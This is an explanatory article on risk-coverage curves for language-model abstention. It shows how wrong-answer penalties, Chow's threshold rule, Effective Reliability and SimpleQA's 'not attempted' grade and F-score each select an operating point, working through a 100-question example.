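# Wrong-answer penalties as single operating points on the risk-coverage curve

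## What does a risk-coverage curve show?

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can answer a factual question or abstain, for example by saying "I don't know". A model that abstains more answers fewer questions, but if it skips the ones it would have got wrong, a larger share of its answers are right. The risk-coverage curve plots the share of questions the model answers (coverage) on the horizontal axis and the share of those answers that are wrong (risk) on the vertical axis. Most published test scores come from a single point on this curve, and when a test deducts marks for wrong answers, one point gives the best score.

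The idea is older than language models. In papers from 1957 and 1970, Chow studied machines that may refuse to classify an input, assuming full knowledge of the underlying probabilities. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) named the risk-coverage trade-off in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. They studied which combinations of risk and coverage a learning algorithm could guarantee from a limited training sample, and they plotted risk rather than coverage on the horizontal axis. In work on language models, the term usually means only the measured curve of one model, with one way of scoring its confidence, on one set of questions.

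### Coverage, selective risk and error mass

Drawing the curve requires a confidence score for each answer, which should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways to get one. A developer can ask the model to state its confidence, or show the model its own answer and read off the probability it assigns to the word "True". Other methods sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they agree, or train a small classifier on the model's internal activations to predict correctness. Whatever the source of the score, the developer sets a threshold, and the system gives the answer if the score reaches it and abstains otherwise.

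Suppose a model faces $N$ questions, gets $C$ of them right and $E$ wrong, and abstains on the rest. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{C+E}{N}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E}{C+E}, \qquad \text{error mass} = \frac{E}{N}.$$

Error mass equals coverage times selective risk. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) call this quantity generalised risk in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. Someone who already holds an answer cares about selective risk, the chance that the model is wrong when it answers. Someone who runs a whole service may care more about error mass, the chance that a randomly chosen question gets a wrong answer. At zero coverage, error mass is zero, while selective risk is undefined, as Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*.

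An error rate means little without the coverage that goes with it. Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first has a lower selective risk (1% against 10%) and a lower error mass (0.05% against 8%). It may still be no better at choosing which questions to skip, because the second model might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident. Comparing the two on this ability requires the second model's risk at 5% coverage, which can't be read from its single point at 80%.

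### A curve from 100 questions

Suppose a test has 100 questions in five groups of 20, and the model's chance of answering a question correctly is 0.95 in the first group and 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.15 in the other four. If the model answers everything, the expected result is 19 + 16 + 12 + 8 + 3 = 58 correct answers and 42 errors, though a real run would vary around these counts. Suppose also that the confidence score is highest for the first group, falls with each later group, and is the same for all 20 questions within a group.

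The curve comes from sorting the questions by the model's confidence in its answers, highest first, and lowering the threshold one group at a time. With only the first group included, the model answers 20 questions and gets one wrong, a selective risk of 5%. With the second group added, it answers 40 and gets five wrong, which raises the risk to 12.5%.

| Groups answered | Coverage | Correct | Wrong | Error mass | Selective risk |
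|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined |
| First | 20% | 19 | 1 | 1% | 5% |
| First two | 40% | 35 | 5 | 5% | 12.5% |
| First three | 60% | 47 | 13 | 13% | 21.7% |
| First four | 80% | 55 | 25 | 25% | 31.3% |
| All five | 100% | 58 | 42 | 42% | 42% |

Every row below the first is an operating point, the coverage and risk that result from one rule for when to answer. Selective risk is an average over all the answers the model gives, so it understates how often the last ones are wrong. At full coverage, 42% of the answers are wrong, but 85% of the 20 answers in the fifth group are wrong.

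A threshold cannot stop halfway through a group, since all 20 questions share one score. A rule that picks at random among tied questions can, and *ShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on image classification, has the formula for the risk to expect. If $t$ questions with $a$ errors come before a tied group of $g$ questions with $b$ errors, then the expected risk after $j$ questions from the group is

$$\frac{a + jb/g}{t+j}.$$

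At 50 questions, halfway through the third group, this gives (5 + 10 × 8/20)/50 = 18%.

Some developers train the model itself to decide when to abstain. Such a model has no threshold to adjust, so Zhang and colleagues plot it as a single point and compare it with another system's curve at the same coverage.

### Knowledge and ranking

The right-hand end of a model's risk-coverage curve depends only on how many questions the model would get right if it answered them all. If it would get 58 out of 100 right, its selective risk at full coverage is 42%, regardless of its confidence scores. How far the curve drops to the left of that point depends on how reliably the confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones.

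With the same 58 correct answers, a different ranking can produce a different curve. If the score is random, a threshold discards right and wrong answers in equal proportion on average, so the expected risk is 42% at every coverage level. If the score ranks all 58 right answers above all 42 wrong ones, the risk is zero up to 58% coverage, then rises to 27.5% at 80% coverage and 42% at full coverage. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures how far real systems fall short of this ideal ordering. In the example, some of the shortfall is unavoidable if nothing distinguishes the 20 questions in the third group from one another, because no score can then separate the 12 right answers from the 8 wrong ones.

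In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models that moderate content, the less accurate of two models was better at ranking its answers by confidence. When the models skipped half the items at random, Gemma-2-9B was wrong on 17.3% of the rest and Qwen2.5-7B on 20.5%. When each skipped its less confident half instead, both had a selective risk (the error rate on the items kept) of 8.4%, so Qwen's better ranking made up for its lower accuracy. Better ranking cannot always do this. Llama-3.1-8B's selective risk fell by more than either of theirs, from 46.4% to 33.2%, but it was still wrong on a third of the items it kept.

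AUROC, a common measure of ranking alone, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reviewed published values for realistic factual questions and found that they cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. The 100-question example, at about 0.83, is toward the high end of that range. They also simulated a model with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%, and found that cutting the error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of the model's correct answers. In the 100-question example, cutting the error mass from 42% to 5% means stopping after two groups, which discards 23 of the 58 correct answers, or 40%.

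### Why calibration leaves the curve alone

Calibration is easy to confuse with ranking. A confidence score is calibrated when it agrees with the actual frequency of correct answers, so that among all the answers with a confidence of 0.8, 80% are right. In symbols, with $s$ for the score,

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid s = t) = t \quad \text{for every confidence level } t.$$

A calibrated score for the example would be 0.95 for the first group, 0.80 for the second, and so on down to 0.15. Replacing those five values with 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95 would make the score badly overconfident, with an average of 0.97 when only 58% of the answers are right. But the groups would stay in the same order, so the model would still answer the same 20 questions first, and the table would not change.

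Applying any strictly increasing function $\varphi$ to the score $s$ leaves the risk-coverage curve unchanged. A question passes the test $s(x) \ge \tau$ exactly when it passes $\varphi(s(x)) \ge \varphi(\tau)$, so the threshold $\varphi(\tau)$ on the new score selects the same questions as $\tau$ on the old one. Coverage and selective risk depend only on which questions are selected, so they stay the same too.

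Calibration doesn't change the curve, but it does change which threshold leads to which point on it. With the rule "answer if confidence is above 0.75", the model answers 40 questions under the calibrated score and all 100 under the overconfident one. Calibration therefore matters a great deal to anyone who wants to set the threshold as a probability. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, found the same pattern in a language model working through multi-step conversational tasks. Its stated confidence was mostly near 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00. Rescaling it produced a very large gain on the logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes heavily, but changed AUROC by only 0.010. In a further comparison, they held the ranking fixed by construction, and the area under the risk-coverage curve was identical under every rescaling.

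Conversely, a score can be well calibrated but useless for deciding what to skip. If every answer in the example had a confidence of 0.58, the score would be perfectly calibrated, since 58% of the answers are right, but the curve would be a flat line at 42%. Real models show milder versions of this problem. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence with agreement among sampled answers, using small Qwen2.5 models and 842 questions. Stated confidence had the smaller average gap between confidence and accuracy, 0.037 against 0.070, but agreement had about twice the resolution, a measure of how well a score separates questions with high success rates from those with low ones. Stated confidence looked well calibrated largely because it stayed close to the overall success rate of 28%.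 A developer choosing between the two on calibration error alone would have picked the worse score for deciding what the model should skip.

The argument requires a strictly increasing rescaling, and some popular recalibration methods don't provide one. Histogram binning replaces all the scores in an interval with a single value. If the first three groups of the example fall into one bin, all 60 questions get a confidence of 0.78. The score is still calibrated, but the model can no longer use it to answer only the first group. Answering 20 of the 60 at random has an expected risk of 21.7%, compared with 5% for answering the first group. For this reason, Rabanser and Papernot advise against binning for selective classification.

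Temperature scaling, the most widely used method, divides the model's raw scores for the candidate answers by a constant before converting them to probabilities. This preserves the order of candidates within a question but can change how questions rank by confidence. Suppose the top answer to one question has a single serious competitor, with a raw score 0.5 lower, and the top answer to another has nine, each 2.8 lower. The top answers get probabilities of 0.62 and 0.65. Dividing the raw scores by two changes these to 0.56 and 0.31, so the first question now ranks higher. In practice the effect seems to be small. When Rabanser and Papernot applied temperature scaling to image classifiers, calibration improved but the distance from the ideal ordering hardly changed.

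### Accuracy and full coverage

Ordinary accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the total number of questions, $C/N$, which equals coverage times (1 − selective risk). An abstention counts in the denominator but adds nothing to the numerator, so it has the same effect on accuracy as a wrong answer, as Zhang and colleagues note. In the example, accuracy rises with coverage from 19% to 35%, 47%, 55% and 58%. Accuracy can never fall as coverage grows, for any model or confidence score, because answering another question may add a correct answer and cannot remove one.

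Accuracy rewards guessing. A model that stops at 80% coverage scores 55%, while one that also answers the fifth group scores 58%, and its 17 additional wrong answers don't lower its score. Error mass has the opposite bias. It is lowest when the model answers nothing, and a model can reduce it by withholding answers at random, without getting better at choosing which questions to answer.

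## Why does a penalty pick out one point on the curve?

Accuracy is highest when a model answers everything, and error mass is lowest when it answers nothing. A test that deducts points for wrong answers takes both into account. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points, the penalised score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{C - \lambda E}{N}.$$

With λ = 0 this is ordinary accuracy. As λ grows, errors cost more, and the coverage that gives the best score falls.

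### From a penalty to a threshold

The total is a sum over questions, so a model can maximise it by deciding about each question separately. Let $p$ be the probability that its answer is correct. Answering earns 1 point with probability $p$ and loses λ points with probability $1-p$, while abstaining always earns 0. Answering is better on average when

$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda} = t.$$

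With λ = 3, one wrong answer cancels three right ones, so answering raises the expected score only if the answer has more than a 75% chance of being right. A test designer who starts with a confidence threshold t can calculate the penalty as λ = t/(1 − t).

| Penalty λ | Threshold t | Expected points for an answer with p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 |

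Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) used these four pairs in their experiments in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The penalty rises steeply near the top of the scale, from λ = 9 at a threshold of 0.9 to λ = 99 at 0.99. The conversion is easy to get wrong. A prompt in a 2025 preprint paired a 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, which corresponds to a threshold of 67%. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of how open models respond to stated scoring rules, reused the prompt and corrected the penalty to 3.

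The expected score for answering also equals (1 + λ)(p − t), so the number of points lost by a bad decision depends on how far $p$ is from the threshold. At λ = 3, answering with $p$ = 0.74 loses 0.04 points on average, and answering with $p$ = 0.15 loses 2.4. Because of the factor 1 + λ, the same misjudgement loses more points under a heavier penalty, so *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), which compares models' choices with this rule under different penalties, divides the factor out.

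Some penalties are too small to make abstaining worthwhile. A blind guess on a true-or-false question is right half the time, so with any penalty below 1 the model should always answer. On a question with four options, the penalty has to exceed 1/3 before abstaining can be better than guessing.

### Credit for abstaining

A test can create the same incentive without negative marks, by giving partial credit for an abstention. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention $t$. Answering then has an expected score of $p$ and abstaining has a certain score of $t$, so the model should answer when $p > t$, exactly as before. If $s$ is a score under this scheme, then

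$$\frac{s-t}{1-t}$$

is the score under the penalty scheme. This formula turns 1 into 1, $t$ into 0, and 0 into −t/(1 − t), which is −λ. Kalai and colleagues mostly used the credit version because they found its incentive simpler to understand: if abstaining earns 75% credit, a model should guess when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Terven and colleagues use a third version, in which a correct answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses $t$ and an abstention earns 0. Answering then has an expected score of $p - t$.

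The three versions agree on which of two models did better at a given threshold, but the numbers look very different. In the 100-question example from the previous section, a model that answers only the first two groups gets 35 right and 5 wrong and abstains on 60. With a threshold of 0.75, its totals are:

| Version | Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Total for this run | Total for abstaining on everything |
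|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 1 | 0 | −3 | 20 | 0 |
| Abstention credit | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 80 | 75 |
| Terven and colleagues | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 | 5 | 0 |

A score of 75 on the credit version is no better than that of a program that always prints "I don't know". The choice of version affects rankings once a benchmark averages over several thresholds. Converting from credit to penalty multiplies the gap between two models by 1/(1 − t), which is 2 at a threshold of 0.5 and 10 at 0.9, so averaging penalised scores gives much more weight to the strictest thresholds.

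### Lines of equal score

The penalised score depends only on where the model sits on the risk-coverage curve. The share of questions answered correctly is coverage minus error mass. Subtracting λ times the error mass gives

$$\text{score} = \text{coverage} - (1+\lambda)\times\text{error mass} = \text{coverage}\times\bigl[1-(1+\lambda)\times\text{selective risk}\bigr].$$

The factor is 1 + λ because a wrong answer costs the penalty and also the point that a right answer would have earned.

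The geometry is easiest to see with error mass on the vertical axis in place of selective risk. All the points with the same score $S$ then lie on a straight line,

$$\text{error mass} = \frac{\text{coverage} - S}{1+\lambda}.$$

Every such line has a slope of 1/(1 + λ), which equals 1 − t, and it meets the horizontal axis at a coverage of $S$. The lines for different scores are parallel, and lines further to the right have higher scores. To find the best operating point, slide a line of this slope to the right until it is about to leave the curve. The last point it touches is the best one, and the place where the line crosses the horizontal axis gives the score. On a smooth curve, the slope of the curve at that point is also 1 − t. A heavier penalty makes the lines flatter, so they touch the curve further to the left, where coverage is lower. (On the usual plot of selective risk, lines of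 equal score are bent, and the picture is harder to use.)

The slope of the curve is the error rate among the questions that the model adds as coverage grows. In the example, each group adds 20 questions, and the error mass goes up by 1, 4, 8, 12 and 17 percentage points. The slopes are therefore 0.05, 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.85, or one minus the chance of a right answer in each group. Extending coverage raises the score as long as the slope is below 1 − t, which is equivalent to the rule "answer when $p > t$".

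| Coverage | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 | 18 | 16 | **10** |
| 40% | 35 | 30 | **20** | −10 |
| 60% | 47 | **34** | 8 | −70 |
| 80% | 55 | 30 | −20 | −170 |
| 100% | **58** | 16 | −68 | −320 |

The entries are expected points out of 100, and the best in each column is in bold. The same model, with the same answers and ranking, should answer 100, 60, 40 or 20 questions depending on the penalty.

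Because the curve in the example has corners, a range of penalties can lead to the same point. At λ = 3, the equal-score lines have a slope of 0.25, which lies between the curve's slopes on either side of the 40% point (0.20 and 0.40), so 40% coverage is best. The same is true for any penalty between 1.5 and 4. None of the four penalties in the table makes 80% coverage best, but a penalty of 0.25 would.

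Matching slopes reliably finds the best coverage only when the confidence score ranks the questions well. Suppose it wrongly put the third group ahead of the second. The error mass at 20%, 40% and 60% coverage would then be 1%, 9% and 13%, so the curve would rise steeply, flatten and rise steeply again. At λ = 3 the scores at these points are 16, 4 and 8. Both 20% and 60% coverage score higher than their neighbours, so we have to compare the two directly to see that 20% is better. On this curve, 40% coverage is not best at any penalty. As λ rises past 2⅓, the best coverage drops straight from 60% to 20%.

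### The last answer and the average answer

A threshold of 75% limits each answer's risk of being wrong to 25%, so the average risk can be lower. In the example, at λ = 3, the model answers the first two groups and has a selective risk of 12.5%, half the limit. The last answers, those in the second group, are wrong 20% of the time.

A model that let a quarter of its answers be wrong would score badly under this penalty. To reach a selective risk of 25%, it would have to answer all of the third group and about six questions from the fourth. It would get roughly 14 of these 26 or so extra questions right and 11 wrong, and would lose all 20 points it had earned from the first two groups.

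A model whose selective risk equals 1 − t scores exactly zero, because the bracket 1 − (1 + λ) × selective risk is then zero. So $t$ has two meanings that are easy to confuse. It is the probability of being right above which answering a single question beats abstaining, and it is also the break-even accuracy for a whole test, the share of given answers that must be right for the total score to be zero. A model that follows the threshold rule with accurate probabilities answers only when its chance of being right is at least $t$, so its average accuracy on the questions it answers is normally well above break-even. In the example, it is 87.5%, against a break-even accuracy of 75%.

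### Chow's rule

The threshold rule dates from early work on machines that read printed characters. These machines could reject a smudged character and leave it for a person to read. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, looked for the rule with the lowest expected cost and the rule with the fewest errors at a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out how errors and rejections trade off under the best rule. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, summarised the result as a rule to reject whenever the most likely category has a probability below a threshold that depends on the relative costs of error and rejection.

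Chow's setting has costs instead of points, but the translation is short. Combes and Ferrie (2015), in *Cost of postselection in decision theory*, a paper about quantum measurements that may return no result, give the threshold as

$$1 - \frac{\text{cost of rejecting}}{\text{cost of an error}}.$$

Compared with a correct answer, an abstention on a penalised test loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1 + λ. The threshold is therefore 1 − 1/(1 + λ), which is $t$. The rule also applies when answers aren't simply right or wrong. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states it for any measure of loss: abstaining is the right choice when the expected loss from answering is at least the loss from abstaining. The proof is again to decide each case separately.

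Chow also had the result about slopes. As Combes and Ferrie restate it, if the penalty for an error is 1, the slope of the curve of errors against rejections is equal in size to the penalty for a rejection. They conclude that rejection is most effective at first and becomes less effective as the error rate falls. In the example, dropping the fifth group removes 17 errors and 3 right answers. Dropping the second group, after the last three are gone, removes 4 errors and 16 right answers.

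### Fixing the risk or the coverage

To set a penalty, someone has to decide how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. That can be hard, for instance when the harms from each are measured in different units. A hospital might find it easier to require that at most 2% of the answers it acts on are wrong, and a call centre might need a system that handles at least half of all calls.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, proved that the same kind of rule is optimal for three problems: minimising total loss with a fixed penalty for abstaining, maximising coverage with a limit on selective risk, and minimising selective risk with a lower limit on coverage. In each case, an optimal system answers questions whose chance of error is below a cutoff and abstains on those above it. For questions exactly at the cutoff, it may need to choose at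 random, answering with some fixed probability. The three problems differ only in how they determine the cutoff.

Applied to the 100-question example, the theorem gives the following.

| Request | Coverage | Selective risk | Chance that the last answers are right | Penalty that makes those answers break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 3 | 40% | 12.5% | 0.80 | 4 |
| Selective risk of at most 25% | 65.7% | 25% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
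| Coverage of at least 50% | 50% | 18% | 0.60 | 1.5 |

The final column gives the penalty equivalent to each request. A selective risk of at most 25% is equivalent to a penalty of two-thirds of a point, though it might seem strict enough to be close to a penalty of 3. Because the limit applies to the average, the safer answers allow the system to also give answers that have only a 40% chance of being right, and those are worth giving only if a wrong answer loses no more than two-thirds of a point. Franc and colleagues' formula expresses this gap between average and marginal risk as a constant, never negative, that is added to the target risk to get the cutoff on an individual answer's chance of error. Here the constant is 0.35, which raises the cutoff from 0.25 to 0.60.

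A limit on risk also makes the choice to answer one question depend on the other questions in the test. If someone adds 20 very easy questions, the average risk falls, and the system can answer more questions from the fourth group without exceeding the limit. Under a penalty of 3, the added questions don't change which of the others the system should answer.

Franc and colleagues credit the second and third problems to a 2005 paper by Pietraszek, though Chow's alternative criterion of 1957 was already a version of the third. At a fixed coverage, minimising total errors also minimises selective risk. The theorem assumes that the true chance of error is known for every question. It does not assume that the classifier is good, so it also covers a language model whose answers are already fixed and which only needs a rule for when to give them. A score that ranks the questions correctly is enough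 to build that rule. If the ranking is wrong, as in the case above with two groups swapped, a coverage target of 40% still produces a system with 40% coverage, but no penalty would make that point the best choice.

### When the reported confidence is wrong

Overconfidence that preserves the ranking of the questions does not change the risk-coverage curve, but it can greatly lower the score under a penalty. Suppose the model in the example reports confidences of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 for its five groups, when the true values run from 0.95 down to 0.15. At λ = 3, every reported confidence is above the threshold of 0.75, so the model answers all 100 questions and scores −68, although a score of 20 was possible.

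| Penalty λ | Threshold t | Coverage with inflated confidence | Score | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 58 | 58 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 100% | 16 | 34 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 100% | −68 | 20 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 40% | −10 | 10 |

The loss isn't largest at the heaviest penalty. At λ = 9, the threshold of 0.9 happens to fall among the reported values, so the model abstains on three of the groups and scores only 20 points below the best rule. The third group's value is exactly 0.90, which does not exceed the threshold. At λ = 0, overconfidence doesn't lower the score, because the model should answer everything.

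A misreported probability lowers the expected score only when it falls on the opposite side of the threshold from the true probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes this point about Chow's rule: with a threshold of 0.8, it is enough to know that a probability exceeds 0.8, and whether it exceeds 0.88 or 0.96 makes no difference. At λ = 3, the inflated 0.99 and 0.95 for the first two groups don't lower the score, since the model should answer those groups. The entire loss comes from the other three. Underconfidence can also lower the score, but at a given penalty it can't push the score below 0, which is what a model would get if it reported less than 0.75 for every group and so always abstained.

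Inflated confidence also makes the predicted error rate too low. Chow showed in 1970 that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates alone. If the probabilities are right, the number of questions at each confidence level gives the expected number of errors without checking any answers. In the example, the true probabilities imply 42 errors at full coverage, while the inflated ones imply about 10.

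If the distortion keeps the questions in the same order of confidence, moving the cutoff corrects for it. With a cutoff between 0.90 and 0.95 on the reported confidence, the overconfident model answers the first two groups and gets its 20 points. A distortion that varies between kinds of question is harder to correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. For example, a model that was overconfident about sport but well calibrated on history would need a higher cutoff for the sport questions.

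### Effective Reliability

A developer can also use data to choose the cutoff. Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, did this for models that answer questions about images, using a penalised score they called Effective Reliability. An abstention scores 0, and a completely wrong answer loses a chosen penalty. Other answers earn up to 1 point, depending on how many human annotators gave the same answer. For each penalty, the researchers picked the cutoff that scored highest on a validation set of about 22,000 questions, then applied it to a separate test set of about 106,000.

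Their most accurate model, CLIP-ViL, used a small additional network, the Selector, to predict whether each answer was right. Its results at three costs show the movement along the curve:

| Cost of a wrong answer | 1 − t | Coverage | Selective risk | Score | Score without abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 79.1% | 18.2% | 55.5 | 47.7 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 39.6% | 5.4% | 25.9 | −153.3 |
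| 100 | 1.0% | 11.4% | 0.6% | 8.0 | −2162.8 |

In every row the selective risk is well below 1 − t, as in the 100-question example. The scores are somewhat higher than the formula for lines of equal score would give, because answers that earn partial credit add to the measured risk but receive no penalty. When CLIP-ViL answers every question, its risk is 30.0%, but only about 22% of its answers earn no credit and receive the full penalty.

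The Selector did better than the model's own probabilities at all three penalties. The gap was 0.7 points at a penalty of 1 and 5.2 points at a penalty of 100. Both methods scored the same answers, so the whole difference came from how well the two scores ranked them.

Because the cutoff is tuned on validation data, Effective Reliability does not detect the kind of overconfidence described above. The overconfident model and the calibrated one would both score 20 points at λ = 3, each with its own cutoff. This is reasonable when a developer controls the cutoff and has representative data for setting it. But the score is of little use for judging a model that has to apply a stated threshold to its own estimate of how likely it is to be right.

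How closely the validation questions resemble the test questions also matters. Whitehead and colleagues found that cutoffs chosen for a target risk carried over reasonably well to new questions from the same dataset. *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* (Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues, 2023) mixed in questions written to trick the models and reported that such cutoffs no longer held. Effective Reliability falls in this case, because the cutoff chosen on the validation data stays fixed and each additional error incurs the full penalty.

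Effective Reliability is still used, including for systems with no cutoff to tune. In *Lost in Contrast*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested models that abstain when an instruction allows them to, using photographs and questions from blind users. They reported gains in Effective Reliability for all nine models at penalties of 1, 10 and 100. For the system that Whitehead and colleagues tested, changing the penalty changed the cutoff and so moved the system to a new point on the curve. A system without a cutoff has a single operating point, so changing the penalty only changes how much its existing errors lower its score.

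## What does SimpleQA's "not attempted" grade measure?

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. One question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). The set tests what models know and whether they abstain when they don't know. Another language model compares each response with a reference answer and grades it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Because abstentions have their own grade, readers can calculate both coverage and selective risk from the results, which they couldn't do from accuracy alone.

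### What counts as an attempt

A response is correct if it contains the whole reference answer and contradicts none of it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer anywhere, even tentatively. If it leaves out part of the answer but contradicts nothing, the grader marks it as not attempted. The grading prompt illustrates this with a question about the names of Barack Obama's children:

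| Response, in summary | Grade |
|---|---|
| Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure | Correct |
| One may be named James, but please check | Incorrect |
| I don't know the names, but there are three children | Incorrect |
| Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia | Incorrect |
| One is Malia, but I'm not sure about the other | Not attempted |
| I don't know | Not attempted |

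Expressing doubt doesn't change the grade of a response that contains an answer, so a hedged wrong answer counts as much against a model as a confident one. Half of the right answer scores no higher than "I don't know". A "not attempted" grade doesn't always mean that the model had low confidence, because it also covers requests for more context, advice to search the web, and vague figures such as "more than 50k" when the answer is 120k. The grader applies these rules fairly reliably. Wei and colleagues disagreed with two of the 300 grades they checked.

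The questions are harder than a random sample would be, because their writers kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models was wrong. Declining to answer did not count as wrong. The error rates below are therefore weak evidence of how often the same models were wrong in ordinary use.

### One point for each model

The 2024 results are now history, but they show how to convert the three grades into an operating point.

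| Model (2024) | Correct | Incorrect | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 24.7% | 79.4% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | 25.0% | 77.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 36.9% | 60.4% | 61.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 65.0% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 99.1% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 99.0% | 61.4% |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 63.4% | 71.5% | 88.7% |
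| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 90.8% | 53.0% |

SimpleQA results give only one point on each model's risk-coverage curve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers were wrong less often than GPT-4o's, but it answered far fewer questions. These two points don't show whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better at telling which of its answers were right or was only more cautious.

The two points don't determine whether GPT-4o's risk-coverage curve passes above or below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's point. Suppose GPT-4o had answered only 65% of the questions, as Claude did. If it had dropped questions at random, its selective risk would have stayed at about 61.4%. If it had dropped only wrong answers, its risk would have fallen to 41.2%. Claude's risk of 55.5% lies between these values. GPT-4o's curve would pass below Claude's point if fewer than 27% of the dropped answers were right, compared with 39% of all GPT-4o's answers.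 A moderately good confidence score would be enough to achieve this.

o1-preview is easier to compare with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because it answered more questions and a smaller share of its answers were wrong. If it had dropped questions at random to match Claude's 65% coverage, its expected risk would have been 53.0%, still lower than Claude's. It could have had a higher risk than Claude at that coverage only if its confidence score were worse than chance.

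Two other experiments by Wei and colleagues produced the kind of data needed to draw a whole risk-coverage curve. In the first, they asked four OpenAI models for a best guess and a confidence between 0% and 100%. Accuracy rose with stated confidence but was well below it, so the models were overconfident. In the second, they asked each question 100 times and used the frequency of the most common answer as the confidence score. Accuracy also rose with this score, and for o1-preview it roughly equaled the score.

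Sorting the questions by either score and lowering the threshold would give a risk-coverage curve. The published charts show accuracy at each level of confidence, which tests calibration. Each repeated-sampling chart groups the questions into 30 bins of about equal size, so a reader could approximate the curve by taking a running average of accuracy, starting with the most confident bin. The stated-confidence chart can't be converted this way because it uses bins of equal width and doesn't give the number of questions in each.

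### The F-score

To rank models by a single number, Wei and colleagues used an F-score, the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers among all questions, and correct answers among attempted questions. With $c$ correct, $i$ incorrect and $n$ unattempted questions,

$$F = \frac{2c}{2c+2i+n}.$$

The denominator is the number of questions plus the number of attempts, so $F$ equals twice the accuracy divided by one plus coverage. Each extra attempt increases the denominator, but only a correct one increases the numerator. Unlike accuracy, the F-score therefore discourages some guessing.

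It doesn't discourage much. Wei and colleagues, who credit Adam Kalai with pointing out the problem, consider one additional question on which the model has a 50% chance of being right. If $c$, $i$ and $n$ count the other questions, guessing gives the expected score on the left, and abstaining gives the score on the right:

$$\frac{2c+1}{2c+2i+n+2} > \frac{2c}{2c+2i+n+1}.$$

After cross-multiplication, the left side exceeds the right by $2i+n+1$, which is always positive. A guess with at least a 50% chance of being right therefore raises the expected F-score.

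A much less likely guess can raise it too. Suppose the model has so far left a question unanswered, so that $n$ includes it, and let $D = 2c+2i+n$. Attempting the question takes 1 from $n$ and adds 1 to either $c$ or $i$, so the denominator becomes $D+1$ whether the answer is right or wrong. If the probability of being right is $p$, the attempt raises the expected score when

$$\frac{2c+2p}{D+1} > \frac{2c}{D}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{c}{D} = \frac{F}{2}.$$

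The threshold is half the model's own F-score. In the 100-question example, it rises as the model answers more groups:

| Coverage | F-score | Threshold for the next answer (F/2) | Chance that the next group's answers are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.317 | 0.158 | 0.80 |
| 40% | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.60 |
| 60% | 0.588 | 0.294 | 0.40 |
| 80% | **0.611** | 0.306 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.580 | – | – |

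The model should answer the first four groups and skip the fifth. The threshold at the best point is about 0.31, which is equivalent to a penalty of only 0.44 points for a wrong answer.

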